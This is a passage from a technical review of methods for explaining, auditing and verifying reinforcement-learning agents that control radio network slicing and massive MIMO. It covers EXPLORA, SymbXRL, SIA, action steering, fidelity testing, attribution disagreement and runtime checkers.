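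*inRAN* (Zhao, Zhang and Liu, 2026) does not use reinforcement learning. Its system learns formulas that predict a slice's performance, such as its delay, from the network's state and a proposed action. A search program then looks for the action that uses the fewest resources and should still meet the target with a chosen probability, for example a delay below 100 milliseconds at least 90 percent of the time. The system trains several sets of formulas on different samples of the data and treats differences between their predictions as a sign of uncertainty.

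This makes "why not fewer blocks?" easy to answer. If the formulas predict 95 milliseconds with 15 blocks and 110 with 12, the engineer can see why 12 wasn't enough and can check the prediction for 15 against what happened. On a test network, inRAN met its performance condition 92.67 percent of the time while using about as much capacity as competing methods. The design suits problems with a clear target for the next interval. It doesn't plan several steps ahead, unlike the slicing agent, which can accept a lower bitrate now to shorten the queue later.

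The self-explaining network that Nowosadko and colleagues tested accounts for later rewards, but its opaque weights make it much harder to read than DeRAN's rules or inRAN's formulas.

Zhao and colleagues criticise after-the-fact methods, including Metis, for explaining a fixed model while real networks keep changing. But inRAN also updates its formulas with new data after each round of control, and a round can be as short as one second. An engineer therefore can't assume that the formulas in use at noon still applied at 14:05. At one update a second, an operator would have to archive up to 86,400 versions a day for each controller, or keep the data and random seeds needed to rebuild them.

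## Can a graph of past behaviour show how the agent acts?

DeRAN and inRAN are readable because engineers designed them to be. For an agent that already runs as a neural network, the operator can instead examine the log of its actions and the KPI readings that followed each one. Researchers at the IMDEA Networks Institute in Madrid and their partners have built three systems, EXPLORA, SymbXRL and SIA, that turn such a log into a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). SymbXRL and SIA each try to correct faults in earlier work.

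### EXPLORA: actions as nodes

EXPLORA, which Fiandrino and colleagues built for the slicing agent, gives each distinct action its own node. The node stores the KPI readings that followed the action, and an edge leads from each action to the next one the agent took.

In EXPLORA's worked example, the agent first sets the split to 36/11/3, with waterfilling for broadband and proportional fair for the other two slices. EXPLORA creates a node for this action, waits 250 milliseconds and stores the new readings in it. The agent then keeps the split but changes all three scheduling rules, which creates a second node. When the agent returns to the first action, EXPLORA adds the latest readings to the first node. After half an hour, each common action has a distribution of readings that shows what usually follows it.

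The graph avoids the autoencoder by using the raw KPIs. However, an auditor starts by asking why the agent chose 30/15/5, and the graph shows only what tends to happen after that choice. The auditor still has to infer the reason for it. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) points out that the policy under EXPLORA is still a neural network with its allocation rules hidden in learned parameters.

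To produce an explanation, EXPLORA sorts each pair of successive actions into one of four classes:

- **Same-PRB:** the split stays the same and the scheduling rules change.
- **Same-Sched:** the scheduling rules stay the same and the split changes.
- **Distinct:** both change.
- **Self:** the agent repeats its action.

It then measures how the KPIs differ between the two nodes and fits a small decision tree that predicts the class from these differences. A person reads the branches and turns them into sentences. The 14:05 move belongs to Same-Sched. According to the published summary for the agent trained to favour low latency, transitions in that class reduce the buffer and usually the number of packets sent, which is roughly what an engineer would expect of the 14:05 move. However, about half of all transitions were Distinct, meaning that the agent changed the split and the scheduling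 rules together.

Fiandrino and colleagues tested EXPLORA on the Colosseum emulator in 30-minute runs with one to six users and two traffic mixes, about 28 hours in all. The explanations rest on less data than this suggests. For the agent that favours broadband, the published tree uses 21 data points, and each of its two Same-Sched branches ends in a single data point. According to the summary, Distinct transitions raise the bitrate, but 8 of the 13 data points on the tree's Distinct branches show a lower bitrate. An auditor who received only the summary couldn't have noticed this discrepancy.

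### Why SHAP and decision trees fell short

Fiandrino and colleagues used a graph after trying more familiar tools on the same agent. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, took up to 26 hours on powerful graphics processors for experiments with four or more users, while EXPLORA took 2.3 seconds on average. SHAP's scores also referred to the compressed values. Decision trees trained to predict the agent's action from those values were right between 19 and 59 percent of the time across six configurations.

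Neither result rules these methods out. SHAP scores individual decisions, while EXPLORA summarises four classes of transition, so the two running times are for different tasks. Scoring nine named measurements would have taken much less computation and been easier to read. The trees also worked from compressed values, so the test doesn't show how well they would do with the original readings. No tree can predict every action of an agent that draws its actions at random.

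### SymbXRL: readings as symbols

EXPLORA treats 36/9/5 and 35/10/5 as unrelated actions, and its graph grows whenever the agent tries a new action. *SYMBXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) replaces the numbers with short terms such as inc(users, Q4), which means that the number of users has increased and is now in the top quartile, the highest quarter of the values seen so far. The P² algorithm updates the quartile boundaries as readings arrive, using a handful of markers instead of storing every past value.

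Block allocations are described by their direction of change and size band. In the 14:05 move, the low-latency allocation rose from 9 blocks to 15. With five bands of ten blocks each, this becomes inc(PRB, C1, C2), an increase from the first band to the second. Another term gives the scheduling rule.

According to Duttagupta and colleagues, this graph needs 180 nodes for the slicing agent, while EXPLORA needs 31,752. But 31,752 is the number of actions the agent could take, and EXPLORA adds nodes only for actions the agent does take, so a real EXPLORA graph is far smaller. The figure of 180 also doesn't match the published symbols, since three slices, three directions, five bands and three scheduling rules give 135 combinations, and ten bands would give 270. The graph is compact partly because it describes each slice separately, so a node that records a loss of blocks for broadband doesn't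 show which slice gained them.

The researchers used the symbols to compare the two variants of the slicing agent:

- The **broadband variant** usually held broadband bitrate steady in the top quartile. It kept that slice's blocks in band C4 in 93 percent of cases and responded to changes in traffic mainly by switching the scheduling rule.
- The **low-latency variant** spread its decisions over many more splits and rules, and its behaviour was less stable.

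Both variants kept the low-latency buffer small, and the low-latency variant did so only slightly better. Duttagupta and colleagues conclude that changing the reward weights isn't enough to tune the agent. This is useful to operators, who would expect a bigger difference if they read "low-latency variant" on a product sheet. But the comparison depends on where the quartile boundaries lie. If each variant's quartiles come from its own history, the bottom quartile might end at 0.5 kB for one and 1.5 kB for the other.

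The size bands also need careful reading, because the paper's table lists five bands but its text defines each band as a tenth of the 50 blocks. C4 would mean 30 to 40 blocks under the table's definition and 15 to 20 under the text's. Polese and colleagues reported that the agent usually chose 36 blocks, which fits the higher range. Auditors who used different definitions would disagree about whether the agent gives broadband a large or small share of the blocks.

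### SIA: adding forecasts

Some agents receive forecasts along with current readings so that they can act before the available bandwidth drops. An operator may then want to know whether the agent responded to the current readings or to the forecast. Jabbari, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, designed a system to separate the two. It describes each KPI in up to three parts: its recent change, its current level, and its forecast.

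In their example, throughput rises from 12.3 to 15.7 Mbit/s, and SIA processes it as follows:

1. **Change.** The rise is $(15.7 - 12.3)/12.3 = 27.6$ percent. This exceeds the default threshold of 5 percent, so the first part is "inc".
2. **Level.** SIA compares 15.7 with past readings. It falls at the 72nd percentile, and the band from the 60th to the 80th is "High".
3. **Trend.** The forecast for the next four steps is 14.9, 13.2, 11.8 and 9.7 Mbit/s. A straight line through these points falls by about 1.7 Mbit/s per step. That slope is at the 23rd percentile of past slopes, and anything below the 40th counts as "Dropping".

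The result is inc(tput, High, Dropping), which means throughput has risen to a high level but will probably fall. Without this information, an operator could be puzzled to see the agent reduce video quality just after the connection improved.

The word "Dropping" can be misleading, because SIA ranks each forecast's slope against past slopes and doesn't check whether it is negative. On a morning when traffic grows steadily, nearly all forecasts slope upwards, but the slowest-growing 40 percent would still count as "Dropping".

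SIA keeps a separate graph for each KPI. The nodes are the KPI's symbolic states and the edges are the agent's actions, with a count and an average reward for each. Each state combines one of three directions, one of five levels and one of three trends, so a graph has at most 45 nodes. The slicing agent's nine KPIs would need at most 405 nodes in total, while a single graph of all their combinations could have about 760 trillion.

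### The Influence Score

SIA uses these graphs to estimate how much each KPI mattered to a decision. It first looks up how often the agent took each action when KPI $k$ was in its present state $s_k$, and then averages these shares over all $K$ KPIs:

$$P_k(a \mid s_k) = \frac{\text{count}(a, s_k)}{\text{count}(s_k)}, \qquad P_\emptyset(a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} P_k(a \mid s_k)$$

The Influence Score measures how far the shares for one KPI depart from the average, and reduces the result if that KPI usually goes with a different action:

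$$IS_k = D_{KL}(P_k \,\|\, P_\emptyset) \times \delta(a_t, a_k^*)$$

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. $a_t$ is the action the agent took, and $a_k^*$ is the action it most often takes when KPI $k$ is in this state. For numerical actions, $\delta$ is $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between $a_t$ and $a_k^*$ and $\sigma$ is a setting the engineer chooses.

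A simplified version of the 14:05 decision, with two KPIs, two actions and invented shares, shows how this works.

| KPI and its state | Moved six blocks | Kept the split | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-latency buffer, growing | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.184 |
| Broadband bitrate, steady | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.226 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.6 | – |

The agent moved six blocks, as it usually does when the buffer is growing, so the buffer's $\delta$ is 1 and its score stays at 0.184. When the bitrate is steady, the agent usually keeps the split, which is six blocks away from the action it took. With $\sigma = 3$, the bitrate's $\delta$ is 0.135 and its score falls to 0.031, well below the buffer's. With $\sigma = 12$, the bitrate scores 0.200 and ranks first, even though a steady bitrate usually goes with the opposite action. The record of an Influence Score therefore needs to include the value of $\sigma$.

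SIA is fast because it calculates the scores from counts and never reruns the policy. An explanation takes about 0.65 milliseconds on average, compared with 141 for SHAP and 159 for LIME on the same task. At these speeds, all three would fit within the slicing agent's 250 milliseconds, but only SIA would leave nearly all of that time free. The drawback is that a KPI can score highly even if the policy ignores it, as can also happen with Shapley values averaged over real states.

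### Design faults that SIA exposed

Jabbari and colleagues found a fault in a video-streaming agent that received bandwidth forecasts. Its bandwidth and throughput inputs each had eight values, but the bandwidth values covered three past steps, the present and four future steps, while the throughput values covered seven past steps and the present. The researchers measured how strongly the agent's actions varied with each value. For bandwidth, the near future mattered most. For throughput, the most influential value had shifted to a reading two steps old, apparently because the agent had learned to rely on a certain position in the list regardless of the time it represented.

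They rebuilt the agent so that every related input covered the same period. The faulty version had achieved an average bitrate 1.8 percent higher than an agent without forecasts, and the new one achieved 9.0 percent higher. The alignment may not explain all of the improvement, because the new agent also received forecasts of throughput and delay and used a different forecasting model.

The other fault involved massive MIMO, in which a base station with many antennas sends data to several users at once. The agent chose which of seven users to serve, and serving users from different groups together could cause interference. Its graph showed that it most often gave everything to the group with the best channels, which earned an average reward of 0.73. Giving that group 85 percent earned 0.80.

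Users from more than one group were present in only 17 percent of the steps. In the rest, the agent had no other group to serve, so the two averages came from different situations, and comparing them does not show that the agent made a mistake. The actual fault appeared in the steps with more than one group, where the agent took capacity away from the best group in 72 percent of cases and caused interference.

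Jabbari and colleagues blame the fairness term in the reward, which compares the total data each user has received since the start. Two users who have received 1 and 2 units have a fairness score of 0.90. At 1,000 and 1,001 units the score is above 0.999999, and no single action can change it noticeably. An attribution score for a single decision would probably not have revealed this.

### Steering the agent

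All three systems can also replace the agent's actions, a feature their developers call action steering. Unlike a hard limit, steering replaces a permitted action with one that has had better results in the past.

EXPLORA runs as a separate application between the agent and the base station, and receives each action before it takes effect. Its "max-reward" strategy has four steps:

1. Estimate the reward of the proposed action from the average KPIs stored at its node.
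2. Compare this with the average reward over the last 10 or 20 steps. If it is at least as high, let the action through.
3. Otherwise, look at the actions that have previously followed the agent's last action.
4. Send the one with the highest estimated reward, if it beats the proposed action.

Another strategy aims for the highest bitrate. A third, meant for the low-latency agent, chooses actions with a lower estimated reward, and Fiandrino and colleagues report that it greatly reduced the longest queues. This is odd because that agent's reward already penalises long queues. The strategy could work if most of the reward it gives up comes from the other two slices, but an operator should get an explanation before using it.

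SymbXRL looks for a past state with similar symbols and picks the action that earned the highest reward there. It can also apply an operator's rule. In one test, the rule barred a massive-MIMO agent from serving user 6 for about 500 steps. Deleting user 6 from each action made the reward fall quickly, while choosing past actions that left out user 6 raised it above the unsteered agent's. Steering also let an agent trained for 68 episodes match one trained for 205.

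SIA compares a KPI's present state with its forecast state and finds the action with the best average reward for that change. It overrides the agent if the gain exceeds a threshold, set at 3 percent in the tests, and stops at the first KPI that justifies an override. If the graph has no reward recorded for the agent's action in the present state, SIA counts that reward as zero. The slicing agent has 31,752 possible actions, so many of its choices will have no record, and SIA could override a good action just because it is new.

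| System | Agent steered | Measure | Change from the same agent without steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXPLORA | Slicing | Median bitrate | +4% |
| SymbXRL | Massive MIMO | Median total reward | +11.76% |
| SIA | Slicing | Total reward | +25.7% |
| SIA | Massive MIMO | Total reward | +12.0% |

EXPLORA's gain reached 10 percent at the tail of the bitrate distribution. These figures can't be ranked, because they measure different things on different agents. SymbXRL explained the slicing agent but tested steering on massive MIMO, where Metis, the earlier tree-based system, gained 0.07 percent. Jabbari and colleagues did compare SIA with EXPLORA on the slicing agent's reward, and EXPLORA gained 1.8 percent. Only SIA had forecasts in that test, and they probably account for some of the difference.

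A higher reward also indicates better behaviour only to the extent that the reward function is sound. SIA raised the massive-MIMO agent's reward by 12 percent, but the same study found that the reward's fairness term was faulty. Steering an agent towards a faulty reward can make the effects of the fault worse.

Steering on one-step rewards can also undo an agent's planning. EXPLORA and SymbXRL rate an action by its results within a single step, so they could easily cancel the 14:05 move, which brings a benefit only from the third step. SymbXRL's gain in total reward suggests that this did little harm in massive MIMO, but the risk is greater when a queue takes several steps to drain.

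### Can the operator still use the tool as evidence?

A tool that replaces an agent's actions, rather than only watching them, helps produce the results it reports, and its explanations also justify its own interventions. These interventions may be frequent. Fiandrino and colleagues put action changes at 63 percent on average with a history of 10 steps and 59 percent with 20, though it isn't clear whether these are shares of all decisions or only of those that EXPLORA flagged.

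Steering also changes the graph. Suppose the policy chooses 36/9/5 in 80 of 100 similar states and 30/15/5 in the other 20, and the tool replaces half of the 36/9/5 choices with 30/15/5. The base station then applies 30/15/5 in 60 of the 100 states. A graph built from applied actions would count the tool's 40 replacements as the agent's choices, so the agent would appear to prefer 30/15/5 although the policy chose it in only 20 of the states.

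Building the graph only from proposed actions would not solve this, because the KPI readings that follow a replacement do not show what the proposed action would have done. The operator therefore needs one set of counts for proposed actions and the states in which the agent proposed them, to see how the policy behaves, and another for applied actions and the readings that followed, to see what happened in the network.

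EXPLORA can save the state, action and explanation for later checks. Besides the proposed and applied actions, the record of each replacement should contain:

- the steering strategy, its threshold and the length of history it used
- the estimated reward of both actions
- the past cases behind the estimates
- the version of the graph, with the boundaries of every symbol at that moment

With this information, an auditor can repeat the calculation using a separate copy of the tool that has never controlled the network. The operator should also approve the agent and the steering tool together.

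### Correlation and cause

Averages stored in a graph can be misleading about what an action does. Suppose the slicing agent uses 36/9/5 mostly in quiet moments, and the low-latency buffer afterwards averages 1.0 kB. It uses 30/15/5 only when the queue is growing, and the buffer afterwards averages 2.0 kB, though it would have reached 4.1 kB without the extra blocks. Switching to 30/15/5 therefore roughly halves the queue, but the graph makes it look as if the switch doubles it. A tool that used these averages to steer the agent could take blocks from the low-latency slice just when it needs them.

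Comparing only similar states, as SymbXRL does, reduces this problem. SIA's separate graphs make it harder to avoid, because each KPI is graphed as if it were independent of the others. If the agent moves blocks only when the low-latency queue is long *and* broadband is quiet, each graph shows that it sometimes moves blocks under one of these conditions, but neither graph shows that both are necessary.

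*Context Graph* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correlation from cause more carefully. Its system covers several agents and connects their decisions with the operator's policies, measurements and alerts. The system marks a later KPI change as a "candidate effect" of a decision only if the decision could physically have reached that cell. A separate program then uses a model of the radio environment to estimate what would have happened without the decision. If the actual result differs enough from that estimate, the system upgrades the link to "causes". Answers to operators list the unresolved links separately.

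This is a good format for an audit, although a "causes" link is only as reliable as the radio model. The auditor also has to check where the decisions came from. If an agent doesn't publish its decisions, the system uses standard control records instead and infers the decisions from later changes in the KPIs. An inferred decision shouldn't go into the record as a fact.

### What the symbols leave out

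Symbols make a graph smaller by discarding detail. If the top quartile of the low-latency buffer starts at 2.5 kB, then 3 kB and 30 kB are both labelled Q4, even though 3 kB is a minor delay and 30 kB may be an outage for the customer. The quartile boundary also doesn't depend on the operator's target of 2 kB.

The quartile boundaries also move with the data. If the queue grows over several months, a 3 kB buffer that counted as Q4 in March might be Q2 in June, and the graph would look much the same in both months even though the service had deteriorated. Fixed boundaries at the operator's targets would avoid this, but somebody would have to set them for every KPI and perhaps for every type of cell.

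Choosing the number of categories also takes judgement. Jabbari and colleagues found that fewer than three gave explanations too general to be useful, while more than seven made the graphs slow to fill. A new graph has few past cases, so its early explanations are weak. The researchers suggest filling it from old logs first, which works only if the old traffic resembles the new.

*Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which presents the competing system DeRAN, criticises EXPLORA's and SIA's rules as large, fragmented and hard for operators to understand. This criticism seems fair for a full EXPLORA graph but harsh for a 45-node graph of one KPI. Operators would still need a glossary for terms like inc(tput, High, Dropping), and none of the three teams reports testing whether operators understand them.

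The slicing experiments ran on Colosseum, a network emulator, while the massive-MIMO agents used recorded indoor channel measurements and the streaming agents used bandwidth recordings from 3G and 5G networks. In both of EXPLORA's traffic mixes, every broadband user received data at a constant rate. A graph of past behaviour works best under such steady demand, because similar readings tend to follow the same action each time. In a live cell, a football match or a passing train can change demand within seconds, and the readings stored at a single node may then vary too widely for their average to be useful.

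## How far can an auditor rely on an explanation?

An explanation of the slicing agent that fits ordinary weekdays may fail on the evening of the football match, when an auditor needs it most. Its fidelity is how closely it matches what the policy actually does. For a surrogate, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines fidelity as the share of states in which the surrogate and the policy choose the same action:

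$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\pi_{\text{sur}}(s) = \pi(s)\}$$

Here $S$ is the set of test states, $|S|$ is their number, and the term in the sum is 1 if the surrogate $\pi_{\text{sur}}$ and the policy $\pi$ agree and 0 if they don't. For an agent that draws its actions at random, $\pi(s)$ should be the policy's most likely action.

### Why an average can mislead

An agent that acts once a second makes 86,400 decisions a day. A surrogate with 97 percent fidelity fails to match 2,592 of them. Those errors probably cluster in unusual states. If they fell at random instead, the surrogate would still be a good guide to the agent's behaviour.

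If the agent keeps the 36/9/5 split in 97 percent of its decisions and moves blocks only when the low-latency queue is growing, the single rule "always keep 36/9/5" has a fidelity of 97 percent. But it is wrong about all 2,592 moves, which are the decisions an auditor is most likely to ask about.

The rules that Terra and colleagues extracted from text explanations show a milder form of this problem. In a standard exercise where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, rules with two levels for each measurement matched the agent's action in 87.9 percent of recorded states, but their recall was only 62.7 percent. Recall is how often the rules gave a certain action when the agent took it, and these figures appear to weight every action equally, however rare it is. With five levels, both figures were 91.6 percent, so the extra levels raised the overall match by less than 4 percentage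 points but recall by 29. For antenna tilt, the best match was 80.2 percent and the recall was 72.9 percent, so an operator should ask which tilt decisions the rules miss.

A surrogate can also predict the agent's action correctly for the wrong reason. *xSRL* (2024) tests explanations of agents in which a safety policy can take over from the policy that does the task. It measures separately how well an explanation matches the agent's action, which policy was in charge, and the agent's estimates of risk and reward. Safety explanations were most accurate for the AdvExRL agent, where the explanations identified the policy in charge 59.2 percent of the time and estimated risk with a normalised error of 33.2 percent. An auditor who asks whether the agent acted to avoid a danger needs those two figures more than the match on actions.

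### Testing fidelity where it matters

An auditor can start by dividing the test states into groups and asking for the explanation's fidelity in each. For the slicing agent, useful groups would be states where a low-latency buffer is above the operator's 2 kB target, states with missing readings, and states where a slice is close to its minimum number of blocks.

Fidelity estimates from small groups of states are uncertain. If the surrogate matches the policy in 48 of 50 overflow states, its measured fidelity is 96 percent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 86 to 99 percent. Even 300 independent states without an error show only that the error rate is probably below 1 percent. Logs seldom contain that many independent overflows, because readings taken 250 milliseconds apart are nearly the same. Engineers can create more overflows in a simulator and run the policy and the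 surrogate on each.

The cost of an error matters as well as its frequency. A simple measure is the value lost by following the surrogate:

$$\text{cost}(s) = Q(s, \pi(s)) - Q(s, \pi_{\text{sur}}(s))$$

Suppose 2,500 of the 2,592 errors occur in quiet periods and cause a loss of 0.02 each, while the other 92 occur as a queue builds and cause a loss of 1.2 each. The quiet-period errors add up to a loss of 50 and the others to about 110, so fewer than 4 percent of the errors cause more than two thirds of the loss. The slicing agent has no Q-values, so engineers would have to estimate these losses in a simulator. They should also let the surrogate run the simulated network for a while, since one error can lead to others.

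Fidelity can fall even if nobody changes the policy or the surrogate. Suppose the surrogate matches the policy in 99 percent of quiet states and 70 percent of busy ones, and 7 percent of states are busy. Its overall fidelity is 97 percent. If a new stadium raises the busy share to 30 percent, fidelity drops to about 90 percent and the number of daily mismatches rises from about 2,600 to 8,400. The operator should repeat the test on recent logs, and again whenever the vendor retrains the agent or the cell's traffic changes.

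### Testing attribution scores

Researchers test attribution scores by disturbing the agent's inputs, because a score doesn't predict an action that they could compare directly with the policy's. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they commonly remove the inputs or states that an explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. They can also remove those marked as unimportant, which should make little difference.

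In a related test, *An Explainable AI Framework for Dynamic Resource Management in Vehicular Network Slicing* changes each input in turn and calculates how strongly the change in the output correlates with the importance the explanation gave that input. By this measure, attention weights aligned with Shapley values were more accurate than attention weights alone.

Changing one input at a time can miss the effect of inputs that duplicate each other. Broadband bitrate and packet count usually rise together, so freezing the packet count might not change the slicing agent's decisions if the bitrate still looks normal. An auditor could then wrongly conclude that the packet count never matters, so the auditor should also change both inputs together.

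*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) describes a controlled test of attribution methods for neural networks that plan delivery routes. Afifi deletes the inputs that a method ranks highest and counts how often the network's chosen action changes, then, as a control, repeats the test on a copy of the network with random weights. If the action changes about as often in both, the method isn't identifying anything the network learned. A vendor could easily run this check before giving an operator attribution scores.

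### Saliency maps that suggested the wrong causes

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested the conclusions people draw from saliency maps. A saliency map is an attribution shown as a heat map of the image areas that most affect an agent's output. They searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that rested on such maps. Forty of these claims used the map to propose an explanation, but only three of the 46 had further experimental support.

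The researchers then tested three explanations by changing the games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and can score quickly by opening a tunnel through the wall. The map for one frame highlighted such a tunnel, which fits the popular belief that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If they do, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should be highlighted too. The highlight weakened when the researchers shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern.

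Saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a maze game, often highlighted the score as strongly as the player's own figure. When the researchers reset the score, randomised it, held it fixed or made it count down, the agent's performance fell by different amounts but the maps hardly changed, so an observer couldn't have used them to predict when the agent would fail. Measurements over 1,000 frames also showed no substantial correlation between an enemy's distance from the player and how strongly it was highlighted, although the agent had seemed to pay more attention to nearby enemies. Moving the enemies had almost no effect on the maps.

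Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but can't reliably explain it on their own. The Breakout test refutes the general claim that the agent recognises tunnels wherever they are, but it doesn't show that the agent ignored the tunnel in the original frame.

The slicing agent's inputs already have names, so an engineer doesn't have to guess which pixels make up a tunnel. But the engineer can still make the same kind of mistake by concluding from a high score for the broadband packet counter that the agent recognises when broadband is idle. That claim is much broader than the score supports. To test it, the engineer would have to create idle periods in a simulator at several times of day and with several starting splits.

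### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists worried less about differences in the scores than about methods that ranked different inputs highest, put them in a different order, or gave them opposite signs.

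The researchers turned these concerns into measures. One, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ inputs that two explanations have in common. Suppose one method lists the low-latency buffer, broadband bitrate and machine-type packets as the top three inputs behind the 14:05 move, and another lists the low-latency buffer, low-latency bitrate and broadband bitrate. They share two of three inputs, so their feature agreement is 0.67. Only the buffer has the same position in both lists, so their rank agreement is 0.33.

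In a separate online study of 24 data scientists, 86 percent of the responses came from people who either settled disagreements between explanation methods arbitrarily, such as by picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them. That study didn't cover reinforcement learning, but Afifi found a similar disagreement in one of his route planners. One method gave about 60 percent of the importance to vehicle capacity and customer demand, while another ranked delivery time windows first with more than 40 percent, so the explanation a dispatcher got would depend on the method used.

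*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many reported disagreements between attribution methods aren't contradictions, because the methods calculate different quantities. It recommends checking that both methods explain the same output and group the inputs the same way, then comparing how each treats missing inputs. For example, if one list explains the probability of 30/15/5 and another explains the critic's estimate of future reward, both may be correct. These checks can't remove every disagreement. The paper cites a theoretical result that no attribution method can satisfy all of a short list of desirable properties, including a form of faithfulness.

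Tests of explanations can disagree too. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) analyses why different measures rank the same explanations differently. The measures vary in which comparisons they use, how they assess each one, and how they combine the results. A vendor that chooses the measure after seeing the results can pick one that favours its method, so the operator should specify the measure in the purchase contract. Explanations can also be manipulated to make an unacceptable model look acceptable.

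### A benchmark for written explanations

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations of three reinforcement-learning agents in Crafter, an open-world game. The agents had different rewards, so one looked for diamonds, one hoarded items and one avoided attacking monsters. An accurate explanation had to describe the particular agent as well as the game.

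For each explanation, a language model wrote five predictions of what the agent would do if part of the state changed. Software then made each change and ran the agent to check the prediction.

| Source of the explanation | Correct predictions | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard with the output of several explanation methods | 20% | 0.26 |
| Language model without explanation tools | 14% | 0.99 |
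| Language model with tools | 17% | 0.99 |
| The same, asked to reconsider its draft | 18% | 0.96 |
| The same, with claims tested on the agent | 46% | 0.97 |

The language models wrote fluently in every case, so an operator can't judge an explanation's accuracy by how well it is written. Asking the model to reconsider its draft barely helped. The version that scored 46 percent divides its draft into separate claims, checks the doubtful ones by changing the state and rerunning the agent, and removes or rewrites those that fail. If falling broadband demand were the draft's reason for the 14:05 move, this version could test that claim by raising the broadband readings and checking whether the agent still favoured 30/15/5.

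These percentages don't show how many statements in an explanation are true. The predictions come from the explanation itself, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may get easier tests. No people took part, and the benchmark has only 41 questions about a single game. The best method also has an advantage because both it and the scoring system change a state and rerun the agent. An auditor would want to do the same, so this advantage is no reason to dismiss the result. The extra checking raised the text the model processed per question from about 14,900 tokens (word fragments) to 38,700.

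The researchers also tried three familiar datasets on diabetes, credit and repeat offending. A language model without any explanation tools scored 0.74 on these, compared with 0.5 for guessing, probably because it already knew what usually predicts these outcomes. A model that knows radio engineering could also write a sensible account of the slicing agent without learning anything about it. An auditor's checks should therefore include states where the agent does something an engineer wouldn't expect.

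### Explaining and verifying

An explanation gives the reason for an agent's action. Verification shows that the agent can't break a stated limit, or that it didn't during a certain period. An auditor may have one without the other. The slicing agent could have a good reason for a split that breaks a limit, and it could respond to a dead counter for years without breaking any.

A complete and accurate log of the applied splits is enough to show that the agent didn't break a limit. Software can check the log without any information about the neural network.

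Showing that the agent can't break a limit is much harder. *On AI Verification in Open RAN* (Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues, 2025) describes formal methods that try to prove a property for every possible input, for example by turning the neural network into a set of equations and logical conditions for a solver. These methods give strong guarantees but become slow as the neural network grows. The slicing agent's actor has 150 neurons. If each one either passes its signal on or blocks it, as in many neural networks, there are $2^{150}$ possible patterns, or about $10^{45}$. Solvers can rule out many patterns at once, but the work still grows quickly.

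Reinforcement learning makes proofs harder because each action affects the readings that lead to the next one. The difficulty grows exponentially with the number of steps. A proof about a queue that takes five steps to drain also needs a model of traffic and radio channels. An agent that acts every 250 milliseconds can't wait for such a proof. Other methods estimate the probability that the agent will break a limit, which takes less computation but gives a weaker guarantee.

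Engineers can avoid the problem for a minimum number of blocks by verifying that limit outside the agent. They only have to prove that the short program enforcing it works and that every action passes through it. They can't do the same for a guarantee like "the queue will always clear within a second", because that also depends on the users.

### A tree that checks the agent while it runs

Soundrarajan and colleagues propose a faster check for Open RAN, the open network architecture in which the slicing agent runs. Their checker uses decision trees and would run beside the agent in the near-real-time controller. It uses each user's bitrate, number of packets and buffer size to predict whether the user belongs to the broadband, machine-type or low-latency slice. The operator already knows each user's actual slice and can compare it with the prediction. The idea is that each slice has its own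 pattern of readings under a well-trained agent, so a wrong prediction may mean that something has changed.

The checker can raise an alarm when a slice's readings drift from their usual pattern, when the agent assigns a user to the wrong slice, or when the agent makes conflicting predictions from similar readings at different times. If a check fails, the operator could update the agent, take it out of service, replace it or ask a person to investigate.

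The researchers trained the checker with less than 0.1 percent of the samples used to train the agent, and tested it on 10,000 samples for each of two agents. They had few samples for the agent that favours broadband, so they used a generative model to produce more.

| Agent | Broadband users recognised | Machine-type users recognised | Low-latency users recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
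| Favours broadband | 81% | 82% | 81% | 82% |
| Favours low latency | 98% | 87% | 87% | 91% |

Soundrarajan and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy for the first agent to an overlap between broadband and machine-type readings. This overlap can't be the whole reason, because the checker also recognised low-latency users less often. The artificial samples may have contributed.

The researchers say the checker is fast enough for the near-real-time controller, but they don't report how long a check takes. This omission is minor because a tree of limited depth needs only a few comparisons, so a check should easily finish within 250 milliseconds. The number of false alarms is a bigger problem. With one check per decision, an error rate of 18 percent would produce about 62,000 wrong predictions a day for a single user, and 9 percent would produce about 31,000, too many to investigate individually.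 An operator could instead track the error rate and raise an alarm if it rose from its usual 18 percent to, say, 30 percent for an hour.

The checker also checks only the users' readings, not the split the agent chose. Those readings depend on the users' traffic as well as on the agent. In the ColO-RAN training traffic, a broadband user received about 90 times as much data as a machine-type user, so a tree could often distinguish the two whatever the agent did. Soundrarajan and colleagues take the high accuracy as evidence that the agents are robust. A better test would be to damage an agent deliberately, for example by freezing one of its inputs, and measure how soon the checker detects the fault.

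The checker tests for consistent behaviour and gives no formal guarantee. An auditor can use its alarms to decide when to look more closely, but an hour without alarms doesn't prove that the agent kept within its limits.

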